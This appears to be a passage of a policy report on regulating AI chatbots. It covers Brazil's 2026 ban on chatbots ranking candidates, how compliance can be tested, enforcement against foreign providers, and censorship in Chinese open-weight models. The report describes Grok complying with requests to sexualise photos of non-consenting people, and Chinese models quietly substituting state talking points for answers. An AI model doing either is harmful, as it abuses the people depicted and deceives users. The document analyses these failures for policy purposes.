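In July, ITS Rio counted an answer as ranking candidates if it put them in order, called one the favourite, gave one more prominence than the others, or named only a few without explaining the choice. Some of these answers are much closer to a recommendation than others.

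When asked in May who would be best at fighting crime, Grok gave a "practical recommendation" that voters consider Ronaldo Caiado the candidate with the best proven record of reducing violence in a state, which breaks the rule on almost any reading. Perplexity called Tarcísio de Freitas "the strongest name" for governor of São Paulo and cited a betting market that gave him an 82.5% chance of winning, although the question was who would be best. Brazil had banned betting contracts on elections a month earlier. Claude typically declined to say who was best and described the main contenders, starting with those who led the polls.

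Researchers quoted by Terra said that in July Claude began every answer about the best candidate by refusing to give an opinion, then ranked the candidates. Claude therefore scored 100%, the same as Grok, although a voter reading the two answers above would probably see a large difference between them. In ITS Rio's published examples, ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek also decline to choose a candidate before describing the race. If the rule forbade only outright recommendations, the breach rate would be much lower, but the institute's totals do not show by how much.

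There is still a good argument for the broad reading. Someone who asks which candidate is best and receives a list may take its order as the answer. In May, few of the chatbots mentioned small-party candidates such as Samara Martins and Hertz Dias. Leaving them out favours the leaders even if the chatbot describes the leaders neutrally. The resolution also bans ranking as well as recommending, so "ranking" ought to cover something that "recommending" does not.

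Even a neutral list of candidates has to put someone first. ITS Rio's questions included who the candidates were, which a chatbot cannot answer usefully without naming them. The broad reading also forbids a chatbot to present poll results with the leader at the top, as Brazilian newspapers regularly do. The court could settle most of these problems by giving a few examples. It might allow a complete list in alphabetical order, and allow poll results only when the user asks for them and the answer names the pollster and date.

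In March, Meta AI avoided ranking any candidates by blocking election questions, but this also kept basic information from voters. When testers asked who was running for president, it replied that it had found no specific information about candidates for that year.

Counting rankings also misses other possible breaches. In March, Claude answered a question about crime by setting out the candidates' positions, then warned that tough rhetoric promised more guns and "more licence to kill". The ban was not yet in force, but a court applying its second clause could treat such a warning as disfavouring the candidates who used that rhetoric, even if the answer listed all the candidates alphabetically.

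About 4% of answers contained false information in both March and May. The errors in March were worse, and included a statement by Perplexity that Brazil would hold no presidential election in 2026. In May, the chatbots were more likely to give out-of-date party memberships. In the July round, the chatbots invented more information about candidates for governor than about presidential candidates, especially in the north and north-east. The share of answers that mentioned official sources rose from 12% in March to 30% in May. Gemini's share rose from 8% to 58% while its ranking rate stayed at 91%, because it had started referring voters to the electoral authorities at the end of answers that still ranked the candidates.

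### How many answers a regulator needs

Eleven answers are too few to compare chatbots precisely, but they can be enough to prove a breach. If the court tolerated breaches in 5% of answers, a service that just met this limit would produce five or more in 33 answers only about 2% of the time. In July, ITS Rio counted at least 25 for each of the seven chatbots. If the court accepted the institute's definition of a breach, it could conclude without a larger sample that all seven exceeded the limit.

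Proving compliance takes far more work. If a tester sees no breach in n independent answers, the highest rate r that remains plausible at 95% confidence satisfies:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05

For 300 clean answers, r is almost exactly 1%. A single breach among the 300 would raise it to about 1.6%.

| Breach rate the test should rule out | Clean answers needed |
|---|---|
| 5% or more | 59 |
| 1% or more | 299 |
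| 0.1% or more | 2,995 |
| 0.01% or more | 29,956 |

Taken literally, the resolution requires that a chatbot never recommend a candidate, and no finite test can prove that. The court would have to choose a tolerable rate of recommendations before it could use tests to declare any chatbot compliant.

The calculation assumes that the answers are independent, and repeated answers to the same question are not. Statisticians adjust for this by calculating an effective sample size:

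n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

In this formula, m is the number of times the tester asks each question, and ρ measures how alike the answers to one question are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Asking ten questions 30 times each gives 300 answers, but if ρ is 0.2, they provide only as much information as about 44 independent answers. Even if the tester finds no breaches, a breach rate of nearly 7% remains plausible. A tester with time for 300 answers should therefore ask many different questions, in the words voters would use, rather than repeat a few.

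ITS Rio asked different questions, but it asked each one once, from a new account with no conversation history. This makes the rounds easier to compare, although it leaves out users who argue with a refusal and users whose earlier conversations revealed their politics to the chatbot. The May report also does not state how often two people agreed on whether an answer contained a ranking. That figure matters at least as much as the sample size because the definition is so broad.

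### When a model changes between tests

Meta switched to its Muse models in early April, within weeks of the ban. By May, Meta AI was producing tables of candidates and sections on "what the networks say", with slogans taken from supporters' posts on Instagram and Facebook.

A regulator that had tested and approved Meta AI in March would have been wrong about it two months later, whether the new model or a change of filter was responsible. A larger sample would not have helped, because the service had changed since the test, and a test result is reliable only until the next change to the model, its instructions or its filters.

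The ordinance deals with this by requiring companies to update their plans when a substantial change affects the measures described in them, and to notify the court within 48 hours. A switch like Meta's would surely count as substantial, but Meta made its switch almost four months before the duty existed. Routine changes are exempt, and the company is the first to judge what is routine. An engineer who rewrites two lines of a system prompt may not expect the edit to affect answers about Brazilian elections.

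Regular tests would catch changes that nobody reports, so the court would not have to rely on companies to disclose them. Giving each of seven chatbots 299 questions a month from April to October would produce 14,651 answers. At a minute each, checking them would take about 244 hours, or six weeks of full-time work for one person, which is a small amount of work for a national electoral authority. The court would have to keep some of the questions secret.

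### From the plans to the vote

The first round of voting was on 4 October, seven weeks after the deadline for the plans. If the court asked a company for clarification or changes to its plan, the company had at least ten working days to respond. Two such exchanges would have taken up most of the campaign, even without counting the time the court needed to read the answers or arrange an audit.

In early September, the electoral prosecutor's office opened an investigation into whether companies that offer generative AI were breaking the election rules. Jornal de Brasília's *Procuradoria investiga atuação de big techs e pede informações ao TSE* (2026) reported on the 5th that the office had asked the court for information from its meetings with the companies. The prosecutors were therefore still gathering evidence a month before the vote. Federal prosecutors also had ITS Rio's May report in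 one of their files. The investigation shows that the prosecutors suspected breaches, but it does not establish that any company broke the law or later paid a penalty.

On 29 September, *Como a Justiça Eleitoral está aplicando as novas regras de IA?* (Archegas, 2026) described a project that had found novel interpretations and difficulties in how electoral courts applied the new AI rules. Those rules cover more than chatbots, including synthetic images and audio in campaigns, but a company deciding how to change its service in the last week before the vote could not rely on a settled reading of the law.

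The timetable made the court's task harder than necessary. The court issued the resolution containing the ban in March, but it did not publish the ordinance on how companies should explain their compliance until the end of July, and the companies' plans followed in mid-August. If the court had published both documents together, it could have questioned the companies by May, when ITS Rio's results already showed widespread ranking of candidates. It could also have used their answers to tell companies which kinds of ranking it considered unlawful.

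Companies have until 19 December 2026, nearly two months after the second round on 25 October, to report on how they carried out their plans. The reports must give the final result for each measure and any important departure from the plan, and the public is entitled to see the non-confidential parts. The reports may help the court write a better rule for the next election, but they will come too late to correct answers given to voters in 2026.

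## Penalties and blocking when the provider is abroad

Anyone with a free account can show that a chatbot ranks Brazilian candidates, but making the company pay a fine or change the chatbot is harder when the company's engineers and most of its money are abroad. A government can fine the company, block its service through app stores or internet providers, or act against its local staff and bank accounts. It can also offer to restore a blocked service in return for changes. All of these measures depend on finding someone inside the country who has to obey.

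### Fines

A fine is useful only if the law covers the service, the right authority imposes it and the country can collect the money. Press TV never paid the £100,000 fine Ofcom imposed on it. Recent attempts to penalise AI companies have had problems well before the collection stage.

Britain's law did not clearly cover Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI develops and his social network X offers to its users. *Top 10 enforcement patterns in AI regulation (July 2026 update)* (Sun, 2026) reports that Ofcom could investigate X over sexualised images made with Grok, but decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction because the chatbot does not connect users with one another. Ofcom began investigating X in January 2026 and was still publishing updates on the case in October (Ofcom, 2026).

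The law covered ChatGPT in Italy, but a court found that the wrong authority had applied it. The Italian data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024 for failings around ChatGPT's launch, such as training on personal data without a legal basis and not checking users' ages. The Court of Rome annulled the decision on 18 March 2026. Under the EU's one-stop-shop rule, a company with a European base deals mainly with the data protection authority in that country. The Irish authority had recognised OpenAI's Dublin company as its base nine months before the fine, so the court held that Italy should have handed over the case. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) explains that this was the first of OpenAI's ten objections and that the court never decided whether the company had broken the law.

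ADVANT Nctm, a law firm, expects the Irish authority to take up the allegations against OpenAI. *Establish, Then Escape?*, an analysis of the ruling, questions whether Ireland has any power over conduct that ended before OpenAI had an Irish base. If it doesn't, no authority in the EU could punish that conduct. About a dozen European authorities are investigating DeepSeek separately because it has no base in the EU. On the Roman court's reasoning, DeepSeek could end all those cases by getting a European company recognised as its base there a month before the first fine. CGTN escaped Ofcom's objections in a similar way, using a satellite rather than a registered office.

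Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in the spring of 2023 achieved far more than the fine. OpenAI cut off Italian users at the end of March and restored the service about four weeks later with a privacy notice, an age check and a way for users to keep their data out of training. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) credits the regulator with forcing these changes, although other European authorities were opening investigations at the same time. The fine came about 20 months after the ban, and the court struck it down 16 months after that.

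### Removal from app stores

A regulator needs the cooperation of Apple and Google, which do business in most countries, and sometimes of the provider, to remove an app. In February 2025 South Korea's data protection regulator recommended that DeepSeek suspend its service while it adapted to Korean privacy law. DeepSeek accepted, and the app became unavailable in Korean app stores on 15 February (Fortune, 2025). The website stayed open (ThaiCERT, *South Korea Temporarily Suspends DeepSeek App Downloads Over Data Protection Concerns*, 2025), so the measure mainly kept new users from installing the app.

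In April the regulator found that DeepSeek had transferred users' data and prompts without permission when it launched in Korea, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek available to download again in South Korea after suspension* (2025). DeepSeek revised its privacy policy, published a Korean version and returned to the app stores on 28 April. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* reported that DeepSeek had accepted only some of the regulator's recommendations.

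DeepSeek's Italian ban, by contrast, was still in place in March 2026. In Korea, DeepSeek had appointed a representative shortly before the suspension and admitted that it had paid too little attention to the country's privacy law. It told the Italians that their law did not apply. Both countries imposed the same penalty, removal from the app stores, and the outcome depended more on whether the company was willing to talk and whether the regulator would accept part of what it wanted.

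### The blocks of Grok in South-East Asia

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could post a photograph of a real person and have Grok edit it to show them undressed or in a sexual pose. At least 23,000 of the resulting images showed children, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026).

Malaysia's communications regulator sent notices to X and xAI on 3 and 8 January, demanding technical safeguards. X's replies relied mainly on users reporting bad images. The regulator rejected this approach because it did not address the tool's design. On 11 January the regulator announced a block, one day after Indonesia became the first country to impose one. The Philippines followed on 16 January.

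| Country | Blocked (2026) | Restored | What the company undertook | What officials said about checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 10 January | 1 February | Stronger safeguards, limits on certain features, a procedure for incidents | They would keep verifying and testing |
| Malaysia | 11 January | 23 January | "Preventive and security measures", not described | X had confirmed the measures |
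| Philippines | 16 January | 21 January | No image manipulation or pornography in the local version | They had checked and were satisfied |

None of the three countries needed a new AI law. They had all blocked sites before over pornography, gambling or illegal sales, so they already had the legal powers and working arrangements with internet providers (Trajano 2026, *Grok*). In the Philippines, the telecommunications regulator blocked Grok within 24 hours of the request, DZRH reported.

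The blocks were easy to get round. In Malaysia, internet providers cut off Grok's own app and website, but TRP's *MCMC Has Temporarily Blocked Musk’s Grok AI (But Not Quite)* (2026) found that the chatbot still worked inside X. A simple explanation is that Malaysia had not blocked X, and an internet provider generally cannot remove one feature of an encrypted service. X could have switched Grok off for Malaysians, but without its help the regulator would have had to block the whole social network. TRP instead put Grok's continued availability down to virtual private networks (VPNs), which send a user's traffic through another country, and to alternative internet address directories such as Google's, an explanation it had partly got from Grok.

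eWeek's *Grok AI Still Works in Indonesia and Malaysia Despite Ban* quotes a reply from Grok's account on X that called the Malaysian block "pretty lightweight". As a barrier it was. But before the block X had sent the regulator two letters about its reporting button, and ten days after it the company was in a meeting with the communications ministry. The embarrassment, and the possibility that Malaysia would block X next, probably mattered more than the number of people who lost access.

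### What changed in Grok

X announced its main changes on 14 January, after the Indonesian and Malaysian blocks and before the Philippine one. For all users worldwide, it stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. It also blocked the generation of such images, through the account and through Grok inside X, but only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", according to the statement quoted by DW.

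X was also under pressure from outside South-East Asia. California announced an investigation on the same day as X's statement, PBS reported, and Ofcom had just opened its own. The three blocks therefore cannot fully explain the worldwide change, and the Philippine block played no part in prompting the announcement. If xAI kept its promise of a local version without image manipulation, that is better evidence of what a single country obtained.

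The statement did not mention Grok's standalone site, and The Washington Times (2026) found the next day that free users could still alter images on X. In the fullest public test, nine Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and each other and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 at the end of the month, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. It often complied after the reporters had told it that the person pictured did not consent. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused identical or nearly identical requests.

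The fall from 82% to 67% could be due to chance (the 95% interval for the difference runs from a rise of 3 points to a fall of 32). By then Grok's public account was producing fewer of the images, so X seems to have fixed the public account but left much of the private chatbot unchanged.

Nobody appears to have published the same test from Jakarta, Kuala Lumpur or Manila, and the local versions may have been stricter. Malaysia's regulator said it lifted its block after "X has confirmed that the required security measures have been implemented", according to Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026). The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026) noted that the regulator did not describe the measures. The Philippine agencies did carry out a technical assessment. "We checked the safeguards that xAI has put in place, and we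 are satisfied," an official told Darang (2026), in *Philippines lifts ban on xAI’s Grok after corrective actions*, but the announcement did not include the number of prompts tested or the failure rate.

Indonesia had the best terms on paper. X Corp, which was already registered there as an electronic system provider, submitted a letter listing its measures, and the ministry called this "a basis for evaluation, not the end of supervision", ANTARA reported. The ministry promised to test the safeguards continuously and to block Grok again if they failed. It does not seem to have released any results. The value of such a condition depends on the test, which an official with 300 photographs of consenting colleagues could have run in about a week.

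Authorities elsewhere that examined X's changes were not satisfied. Sun reports that Brazilian authorities judged them insufficient in February, and that Canada's privacy commissioner found in June that Grok's image generator had broken the law. The same month, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit images still on the platform. Hosting old images is a different fault from generating new ones, but it suggests that the cleanup was not thorough.

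### Turkey's orders over insults

Turkey's complaint against Grok concerned a norm of deference that most of xAI's users do not share, whereas sexual images of children are illegal almost everywhere. In July 2025, after an update that reportedly loosened its safety filters, Grok answered Turkish users' questions with vulgar remarks about President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, the republic's founder Mustafa Kemal Atatürk and the Prophet Muhammad. The Ankara prosecutor went to court on his own initiative, Bianet reported, and on 9 July a criminal judge ordered a block.

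The order applied to particular posts, and the chatbot itself remained available. *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (Global Voices, 2025) cites the Turkish law professor Yaman Akdeniz, who put the number of posts at about 50. Turkey could target individual posts because Grok had published its replies on X, which gives each post its own address and can hide it in a single country. A private conversation with ChatGPT has no public address that a court order could list.

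Blocking posts also leaves the model unchanged. A user could ask the same question an hour later and get a new insult that no order covered. To prevent that, xAI would have had to write instructions for Turkey or train the model to treat three named figures with respect, but the July order only restricted access to existing posts. In September another Turkish court ordered a block on Grok's whole X account on grounds of national security and public order. When IntelliNews' *Turkey blocks access to Grok’s X account* reported the order, nobody had yet carried it out and the account was still visible from Turkey. There is no public sign that either order made Grok more deferential in Turkey.

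### Brazil's block of X in 2024

Brazil has gone furthest in combining these tools against one company. X refused to block accounts that the Supreme Court accused of spreading disinformation and attacking democracy. In August 2024 it closed its Brazilian office, saying that one of the court's judges, Alexandre de Moraes, had threatened its legal representative with arrest. Moraes gave X 24 hours to name a new representative. When it did not, he ordered internet providers on 30 August to block the network and set a fine of 50,000 reais a day, then about $9,000, for anyone who used a VPN to reach it.

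Once X had no local staff left to pressure, the court froze the Brazilian bank accounts of Starlink, a satellite internet company that Musk also controls. In September it took about 18 million reais from Starlink and X to cover X's fines. Starlink at first refused to block X for its customers but complied within days. By early October X had appointed a representative, blocked the accounts as ordered and paid the remaining fines. Moraes restored access on 8 October, 39 days after the block began.

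Few countries could repeat this. Brazil had more than 20 million X users, and X's owner also had a second business there with customers and bank balances. Treating two companies as one because they share an owner is also legally contentious, and Starlink objected to it. But the episode is the clearest case of a provider reversing a public refusal. It may also help explain why X (2026) filed an election compliance plan for the network and Grok on time in August 2026, even though Brazilian users contract with the American company, not a local one.

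### How many people get round a block

A VPN also hides the user's country from the site, so it bypasses local versions as well as blocks. A user in Jakarta who connects through Texas gets the American version of Grok and whatever it allows.

VPN sales jump when a government blocks a popular service. Proton, a Swiss company that sells a VPN, reported that sign-ups from Brazil rose to about 1,600% above normal when Brazil blocked X. That figure comes from a seller, its baseline is unknown, and it doesn't measure how many users stayed on X. Many went to other services. The rival network Bluesky gained more than two million users in about a week, most of them Brazilian.

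In the one careful study of a blocked chatbot, the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries before and after Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT. Italian output fell by about half for the first two working days and then recovered. Italians also made more use of Tor, an anonymous browsing network, and searched more for ways round the ban. Programmers are better than most people at getting round a block, and some may have gone back to working without ChatGPT. The study still suggests that a block delays a determined user by a couple of days.

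Casual users matter more to the provider than the committed users who will bypass a block. Someone who cannot open Grok in Kuala Lumpur has half a dozen free alternatives, and opening one is quicker than installing a VPN. A company can therefore lose a large share of its market even if its most committed users stay.

### The provider's calculation

A company that cares only about money should comply when refusing would cost it more than complying:

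qF + b(1 − k)V > C + S

On the left, F is the fine and q is how much refusing raises the chance that the company will actually pay one. V is what access to the country is worth to the company for as long as a block would last, b is how much refusing raises the chance of a block, and k is the share of V that the company would keep through VPNs and other routes. On the right, C is the cost of building, testing and maintaining the local version. S is the cost in other markets, for instance if users there are put off or other governments ask for the same thing. S can be negative when a change also solves a problem in another market.

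All the figures in this table are invented, in millions of dollars where they are amounts of money.

| | Large country | Small country, costly rule | Small country, cheap rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine (F) | 50 | 2 | 2 |
| Added chance of paying it (q) | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Value of access (V) | 300 | 6 | 6 |
| Added chance of a block (b) | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Share kept despite a block (k) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
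| **Expected loss from refusing** | **101** | **2.8** | **2.8** |
| Cost of localising (C) | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Cost in other markets (S) | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| **Cost of complying** | **10** | **10** | **1** |
| Result | Complies | Refuses | Complies |

The small country is more willing to block than the large one, but it still fails to get the provider to follow the costly rule because complying costs almost as much in a small country as in a large one. Writing and testing a set of election instructions, for example, takes about as much work for two million people as for two hundred million.

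Higher penalties would not help the small country much either, because the company can also leave. Leaving costs the company V, which is $6 million here, so no threat will make it spend $10 million on complying. If the country raised the expected loss from refusing to $20 million, the company would withdraw. Services whose only purpose is to undress people in photographs have already left Australia, and Sun reports that three more did so in June 2026 as the online safety regulator increased the pressure. Australia was presumably glad to lose them, but a country that wants its citizens to have a good chatbot would not want its provider to leave.

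### How well the calculation fits

X could easily meet the demands behind the Grok blocks. Rival chatbots already refused the kind of requests that had led to the blocks, so the technology was available. The change probably also benefited X elsewhere, because it answered critics in California, London and Brussels. X promised changes within days. ChatGPT's return to Italy in 2023 looks similar, since the privacy notice and age check also helped OpenAI respond to the other European investigations.

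Turkey had the largest gap between the penalty it threatened and the penalty it would have needed to make xAI comply. Hiding 50 posts does X almost no harm. But if xAI's chatbot became known for protecting a president from criticism, it would lose credibility with users elsewhere, particularly because xAI promotes it as outspoken. Blocking all of X in Turkey would have been a serious threat, but the court did not order that.

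DeepSeek's different responses to Italy and South Korea are harder to explain, since Italy is not obviously a less valuable market. One possible reason is that accepting that European law applied would have exposed DeepSeek to about a dozen authorities at once, whereas a Korean privacy policy commits it to nothing outside Korea. DeepSeek has not said whether this was its reasoning.

X's conduct in Brazil in 2024 fits the formula only if one counts the owner's principles among the losses from complying. Closing its office and losing a market of that size for 39 days over a handful of accounts made little commercial sense. The formula is weak here because outsiders cannot observe S, so anyone can explain a refusal afterwards by supposing that S was large. It is more useful to a government deciding what to change. The government can raise q by requiring a local deposit or finding assets, raise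 b by enforcing a block once, and lower C by writing a precise rule and supplying the test questions.

### Small countries acting together

Suppose five countries like the small one in the table adopt the same costly rule and all threaten to block. The company's expected loss from refusing is then $14 million (5 × 2.8). Building the local version costs $4 million, and adapting it to each further country costs, say, half a million. With the $6 million cost in other markets, complying comes to $12 million, so the company complies. With only four countries, it would refuse, because its expected loss would be $11.2 million and complying would cost $11.5 million. It would also refuse if the five countries wrote five different rules, each needing its own $4 million version, because complying with them all would cost $26 million.

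Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines imposed their blocks within a week of each other over the same complaint, but each negotiated alone. The Philippines restored access after five days, while the other two were still blocking, and the three did not obtain common safeguards or a shared test. Trajano argues that the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), to which all three belong, should agree on standards for such tools, including risk assessments and talks with regulators before launch. Otherwise, she warns, companies will face a patchwork of rules and people will be least protected where the rules are weakest. A joint test would be the easiest first step, because the three governments wanted the same images removed and could have shared one set of photographs and one team of testers.

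The European Union is the strongest existing example of pooled bargaining power, but its record on Grok shows how slowly that power can be used. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced a formal investigation on 26 January, after Malaysia and the Philippines had already imposed and lifted their blocks. On 3 December, in the week that a new EU ban on AI undressing tools took effect, Vergnolle was still describing that investigation as a test of whether Europe can enforce the rules it has. Twenty-seven countries acting through one institution can threaten a company with far more than a ministry in Manila can, but the ministry can act in a day, while the EU has to build a case that will survive in court.

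Pooling also works only for rules that several countries share. ASEAN's members could readily agree to ban sexual images of children. But the Philippines has no equivalent of Thailand's law against insulting its king, so a provider that built a Thai version to comply with that law couldn't reuse the work there, and Thailand would have to bargain for compliance on its own.

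## Open-weight models, local hosts and resellers

If meeting a small country's requirements would cost a foreign provider more than the country's market is worth, the country can instead run an open-weight model on domestic servers and pay for the changes itself. It can do this without the developer's agreement or knowledge.

Once someone has downloaded the weights, the developer cannot update that copy or switch it off. Ordering the developer to correct the model's answers does not change copies already in use, so the government has to regulate whoever runs the copy, alters it or builds it into a product. These are often local companies with offices and bank accounts, which makes them much easier to fine than a company in California or Hangzhou.

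Many of the open-weight models that developers use come from China. In the first half of 2025, 39% of the fine-tuned models created on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, were based on Alibaba's Qwen models, according to *Guided Intelligence* by Colville, Yang and colleagues. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency funded the study, which covers Chinese models.

### Duties of hosts and modifiers in the EU

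The EU's AI Act assigns duties by role and treats the developer of a general-purpose model as its provider. A provider that publishes the weights under a free and open licence is exempt from most of the documentation duties and from appointing a European representative, unless the model is capable enough to pose a systemic risk. The provider must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data.

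A European company that builds a chatbot on those weights and sells it under its own name becomes the provider of the chatbot. It normally becomes the provider of the model too only if it changes the model substantially. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set the threshold at a modification that uses a third of the computing power used to train the original, and the company's duties as model provider then cover only the modification. A company can also take on these duties by bringing a model into the EU when its developer has clearly excluded that market.

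Ordinary retraining falls far below that threshold. DeepSeek trained V3, the base for its reasoning model R1, on 14.8 trillion tokens. The American search company Perplexity later retrained R1 on about 40,000 prompts to remove Chinese censorship. At a generous 2,000 tokens per prompt, that is 80 million tokens. The computing power used in training grows roughly in line with the number of tokens, so Perplexity would have needed about 60,000 times as much training to reach the threshold. A company can therefore reverse or replace a model's position on Taiwan without taking on the developer's duties.

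The rules are stricter for high-risk uses such as recruitment or public benefits. A company takes on the provider's duties for these uses if it puts its own name on the system, modifies it substantially or converts a general system to a high-risk use. Colville and colleagues argue that this encourages companies to leave a cheap Chinese model as it is, because retraining brings paperwork. That is plausible for high-risk systems, but the threshold gives an ordinary chatbot company little reason to avoid retraining.

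Colville and colleagues' more serious criticism is that companies must tell users they are talking to an AI, but don't have to say whose model it is. A developer can rename a version of DeepSeek's model, and a second company can then offer it to Europeans without mentioning DeepSeek. Colville and colleagues would make companies disclose the underlying model, which would cost very little and let a school or ministry know which faults to test for.

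### What the weights contain and what the app adds

Some of the censorship users see in a Chinese chatbot comes from filters outside the model. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, a 2025 audit, tested R1 on 646 politically sensitive topics through DeepSeek's own API and found that it sometimes returned the error "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer, which points to such a filter. A company that runs its own copy of the model avoids that filter but keeps any censorship trained into the weights.

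Much of the censorship in DeepSeek's R1 is in the model's weights. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 English questions that R1 censored but three American models did not treat as harmful. The censorship persisted when R1 ran privately, away from DeepSeek's servers. In 97% of cases, R1 skipped its usual visible reasoning and gave a stock answer favourable to China instead of refusing, so a test that counted only refusals would have missed nearly all of the censorship.

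The team selected questions that R1 censored in English, so the English rate is 100% by design. When given translations of the same questions, R1 censored 99.6% in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. DeepSeek-V3 censored only 13% of the English questions, which suggests that much of the behaviour came from R1's later training. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), which compares the internal workings of different models, also identified a feature linked to Chinese government positions in both R1 and Qwen3.

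An app can answer some sensitive questions more openly than its downloadable weights do, and others less openly. Colville and colleagues compared the downloadable version of Kimi K2 Thinking, made by the Beijing company Moonshot, with the chatbot on Kimi's international website. The downloadable version kept close to the Chinese government's line on Xinjiang, Taiwan's democracy and religious freedom. The chatbot could search the internet, and on some of these subjects it gave balanced answers that drew on sources such as Human Rights Watch. On others it began to answer from international sources, then stopped and displayed a refusal. A European developer who tried the website and then downloaded the weights would get a noticeably different product.

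These norms protect the Chinese state in particular. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, asked four Chinese models for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, changing only the city names and the word for the government. The models refused 86% of requests set in China, 24% of the same requests set abroad and 29% of those set in invented places. Kimi, for example, helped to organise a petition in a Canadian city but sent the user to official channels when the cities were Chinese. Four American models also refused more often when the setting was China, but at much lower rates, refusing 23% of requests set there and none of those set abroad.

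The Chinese models refused requests to organise people more often than requests to express an opinion. They refused 54% of requests to mobilise people in support of the government, and 42% of requests that criticised it without organising anyone. When the requests were in Chinese, 23% of the answers avoided them without openly refusing, compared with 2% in English. The experiment could not separate the effects of the model weights from those of the providers' filters. Still, a government that wanted a model to defer to its own rulers would not get one just by importing Kimi.

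A Chinese model might change the subject to China when asked about another country. The Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS), a think tank in Bratislava, asked four Chinese models 40 questions about Taiwan and each of 36 countries, using OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to various hosts. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026) reports that the models answered questions on food, geography and education normally. On press freedom, protest or foreign policy, they often gave Chinese official statements instead of an answer, whether or not the country was friendly to China. The table shows how often this happened on the ten most sensitive topics.

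| Model | Questions in English | Questions in Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | About 14% | About 14% |
| Average | 24% | 59% |

Another AI model, Claude, scored the answers, and each model was asked each question only once per language. The hosts behind OpenRouter may also have added instructions. Even with these limitations, the differences between the models are too large to ignore. In Mandarin, Kimi inserted official statements about six times as often as Qwen, although all four models worked under the same Chinese regulations. A ministry choosing a Chinese model should test the exact version it plans to use, in its own language.

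Older models varied just as widely. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, most of them from 2023. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the questions, while the American ones refused at most 3%. Some answers were invented, including one that described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

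Chinese models seldom refuse everyday business questions. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) recorded 18 refusals (0.08%) in 23,736 attempts by eight Chinese models to answer questions about company reports. All three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about the distiller Kweichow Moutai, whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. Refusals also depended on which company hosted the model, so a model that answers every question on one host may refuse some on another.

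American models carry norms too, including some Chinese ones. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026) compared how 19 models described 3,991 political figures, and found that how favourable the descriptions were varied with the model's region of origin and the language of the question. Fortune (2026) describes a study in *Nature* in which Claude and GPT models could reproduce distinctive phrases from Chinese state-coordinated media at rates of 3% to nearly 10%. The models probably picked up the phrases from web training data.

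### R1 1776 and what remained

Perplexity published its retrained version of R1 in February 2025 and named it R1 1776, after the year of the American Declaration of Independence. The company had identified about 300 topics that the original censored and built its 40,000 multilingual training prompts around them. According to its description of the model, *R1 1776*, human reviewers and AI models then checked the model's answers to more than 1,000 sensitive questions. The retrained model matched R1 on tests of mathematics and reasoning.

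Outside tests gave mixed results. Naseh and colleagues put their 10,030 questions to R1 1776 and received no refusals or stock answers. But when they got the original R1 to answer the same questions properly, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judged the original more accurate in 58% of comparisons. For instance, R1 1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader of the 1989 protests. AI judges make mistakes and the margin was modest, but a model that has learned to answer forbidden questions may still answer them wrongly.

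The China Media Project (2025), a research group that studies Chinese media, tried the free version of R1 1776 in early March. It found more nuance in English but little change in Chinese, where the model still called Taiwan "an inalienable part of China since ancient times".

Compression may be part of the explanation. Companies often store each weight with fewer digits, which saves memory and usually reduces quality only slightly. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) tested a smaller, 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776 with and without compression. The compressed model refused ten groups of topics sensitive to the Chinese government, while the uncompressed one refused none. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company had evaluated the uncompressed model but was running the compressed one in its live service for developers.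 Perplexity had corrected this by 8 April 2025.

Compression cannot explain everything the China Media Project saw, because the compressed model also refused in English. But the episode shows how easily a host can undo its own changes to a model. Perplexity's page lists 12 compressed versions of R1 1776, and a regulator that approved the full model would know very little about any of them.

Volunteers have published "uncensored" versions of R1 that no longer refuse. When the China Media Project (2025) asked one of them about Taiwan in June 2025, the model gave the official Chinese position. Removing a refusal is a fairly narrow change, whereas the official account of Taiwan's history can appear in many kinds of answer. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) treats R1's censorship as something that can be removed, though not cleanly, and the tests of R1 1776 support that description.

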